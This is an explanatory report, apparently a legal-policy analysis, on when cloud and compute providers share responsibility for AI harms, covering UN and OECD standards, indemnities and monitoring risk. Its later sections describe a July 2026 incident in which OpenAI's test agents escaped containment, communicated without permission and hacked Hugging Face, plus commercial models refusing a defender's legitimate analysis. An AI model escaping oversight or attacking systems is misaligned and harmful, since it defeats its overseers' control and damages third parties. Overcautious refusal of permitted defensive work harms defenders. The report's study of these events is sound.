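A company causes harm when its own conduct is enough to produce it, for example when a cloud company's staff read a journalist's files and expose her sources. It contributes when it helps or encourages someone else to do harm. In both cases it should stop and help remedy the damage. A company is directly linked to harm when it hasn't contributed, but a business partner does harm that is connected to the company's product or service. It should use whatever influence it has to prevent or reduce the harm, but the Principles don't require it to compensate the victims.

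An infrastructure provider whose customer's users commit fraud is normally linked to the harm, but it can move towards contributing to it if it learns that the fraud is continuing and does nothing. The UN human rights office similarly advised in 2017 that a bank could come to contribute to a client's abuses if it knew of them and failed over time to take reasonable steps. Practical help also deepens a provider's involvement. If Microsoft's engineers worked daily with Israel's Unit 8200 on the design of its surveillance archive, as +972 Magazine reported, the company was more deeply involved than a provider that only rented out the same storage.

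Under the Principles, a company that is linked to harm and has too little influence should try to gain more. If it can't, it should consider ending the relationship, and whom that would hurt. Contract terms determine much of a provider's influence. CoreWeave gave up the right to suspend or terminate for misuse in its agreement with OpenAI, so it could do little more than complain. By the Principles' standard, a provider should consider how much influence it is giving up before it signs.

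The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026. It applies the OECD's existing standards for responsible business to companies that supply inputs to AI, develop it or use it. Under the guidance, companies should adopt a policy, look for risks in their own work and their business relationships, act on the most serious ones, check whether the action worked, report on it, and help remedy harm they caused or contributed to.

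For a compute provider, this means examining a new customer in proportion to the danger it poses. A company selling surveillance tools to a repressive government needs far more scrutiny than a start-up making a recipe assistant. Under the OECD's standards, the company that does the harm remains responsible for it, even when its suppliers should have used their influence to prevent it.

Neither the UN nor the OECD can fine a company for ignoring these standards. Anyone can complain to one of the national contact points that governments run under the OECD's guidelines. These contact points offer mediation and may publish findings. The standards have more force when a lender, investor or customer writes them into a contract.

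### What an indemnity changes

An indemnity determines which company ultimately pays, but not whom a victim may sue or the state may punish.

Suppose an AI system causes $100 million of economic losses, and a California jury finds the developer 90% responsible and the compute provider 10%. California generally lets victims collect all their economic losses from either company. If they collect the $100 million from the provider, it can normally recover $90 million from the developer, or the full amount if it has a full indemnity from the developer.

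| Situation | Victims receive | Provider finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity; developer can pay | $100 million | $10 million |
| Full indemnity; developer can pay | $100 million | $0 |
| Full indemnity; developer is bankrupt | $100 million | $100 million |

A provider should worry most about a developer going bankrupt, since a start-up that causes a disaster may not survive it. Insurance or a guarantee from a parent company would protect the provider better than the start-up's promise alone.

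A regulator can also fine the provider for breaking export law, whatever its customer has promised. Courts often refuse to enforce indemnities for deliberate wrongdoing. In California, a promise to indemnify someone for a future act is void if that person knows the act is unlawful when doing it. A provider that knowingly takes part in a crime may therefore lose its indemnity.

An indemnity can still give the right company an incentive to prevent misuse. OpenAI's uncapped indemnity to CoreWeave for misuse puts the cost on OpenAI, which can see the prompts and close the accounts, but it also gives CoreWeave less reason to watch for misuse.

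### Whether monitoring adds to a provider's exposure

Providers' lawyers sometimes advise against looking for misuse, because a company that finds it can no longer claim it didn't know. The case for that advice is weaker in the United States after *Taamneh* and *Cox*. If knowledge alone doesn't make an ordinary service liable, a provider risks less by looking. The two rulings also give providers little reason to act on what they find.

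A provider that knows about misuse still faces a greater risk of liability under negligence and nuisance law, particularly if it could easily have prevented a serious injury. Ignorance also offers less protection under export law, because of the rule against self-blinding (deliberately avoiding information).

Under Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its liability exemption merely because it investigates voluntarily, in good faith and with care. But if it finds something plainly illegal, it has to act on it.

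An automated alert is weak evidence that a provider knew of misuse, since most alerts about rare misuse are false. A provider can protect itself by recording why it closed each alert and assigning enough staff to follow up the serious ones. Collecting thousands of alerts without reading any would leave it in a worse position.

A provider that promises to monitor for misuse can take on more legal risk than one that monitors without promising to. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, supports liability for someone who undertakes to protect others and does it carelessly, if the carelessness increases the danger or people relied on the protection. A provider that tells hospitals it will detect attacks launched from its servers therefore takes on much more risk than one that reserves a right to investigate complaints. A provider that makes such a promise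 should also make sure its contract lets it act on what it finds, because evidence of a continuing crime is of little use if it has given up the right to suspend service.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to findings by the research groups METR and Redwood Research described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). No human directed the attack. OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the models, so the two layers did not have their usual argument over who is responsible.

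OpenAI had the earliest warning signs. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident over damage to one of its internal systems. The leaders handling it did not know how significant the earlier observations were, and OpenAI resumed the tests after repairs. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

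Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew who was responsible. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved, which it announced on 21 July. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

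Hugging Face also ran into other companies' use restrictions when it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked its requests. Hugging Face instead ran a downloadable Chinese model on its own machines.

The incident also involved an infrastructure provider, Modal, a New York company that runs a cloud platform for AI work (Nolan, 2026, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*). The agents took over a customer's application on Modal and used it as a base for the later attack. In *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, Modal says that its platform was not compromised and that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet without a login. Modal has an interest in saying so, but if its account is right, the customer could have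 closed the opening far more easily than Modal could have monitored everything its customers ran.

| Company | What it could see | What it could have done | Named as a defendant by California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of OpenAI's hardware | Probably load and network traffic | Little, unless OpenAI told them which machines should be offline | No |
| OpenAI | The agents' reasoning and actions, with warning signs from late May | Isolate the tests properly, watch them and stop them | Yes |
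| Modal | Activity on its platform, but not necessarily its purpose | Warn customers about open applications; suspend one once it knew of the abuse | No |
| Modal's customer | Requests to its own application | Require a login | No |
| Hugging Face | The intrusion into its own systems | Find its security flaws sooner; detect and expel the agents, as it did | No; it was the victim |

A company supplying OpenAI's hardware would have had trouble recognising the escape, because internet traffic from an AI developer's servers is normal and only OpenAI knew that these agents were supposed to be offline. A contractual ban on hacking would not have helped the supplier detect it. Restrictions on customers also do little against intruders. At Modal, a use restriction would have bound the customer but not OpenAI's agents, which had no contract with Modal.

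California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with the rights of the community as a whole. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue.

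All four questions point to OpenAI, and the state's case raises most of the same issues. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that the agents had escaped, removed safeguards during testing, put growth ahead of safety, and misled the public with assurances of strict control and constant oversight. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

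The two sides will probably argue most about foreseeability. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI has called it a "warning shot" for the world. The exact route was hard to predict, but OpenAI had reduced safeguards, was asking agents to break into software, and had already seen some of them reach the internet. American courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, which favours California, but they haven't yet ruled on these allegations.

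California doesn't need *Taamneh*, which concerns helping somebody else do wrong, because OpenAI ran the agents itself. The state's claims also don't generally require proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Proving intent could be a serious obstacle under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which mostly punishes intentional or knowing intrusions. Alston & Bird (2026) found no cases on criminal liability under that Act for autonomous hacking by AI agents.

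Hugging Face can't rely on the state's suit to cover its losses, because the penalties go to public funds. The federal Act lets victims of an intrusion sue for damages, but Hugging Face would have to show whose intention counts when software chooses the target. The Act also bars claims for negligent design of hardware or software, which would protect the chip maker and might help OpenAI.

Four days before California sued, a group of non-profits brought a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies over similar incidents. Google and SpaceX also rent out computing power, but Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) groups them with the others as "Frontier AI Companies" because of the models they develop.

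California also listed "Does 1–100" as defendants, a standard placeholder for people or companies that a plaintiff can't yet identify. If evidence showed that a hardware supplier had recognised the attack and helped it continue, the state could try to add that supplier to the case.
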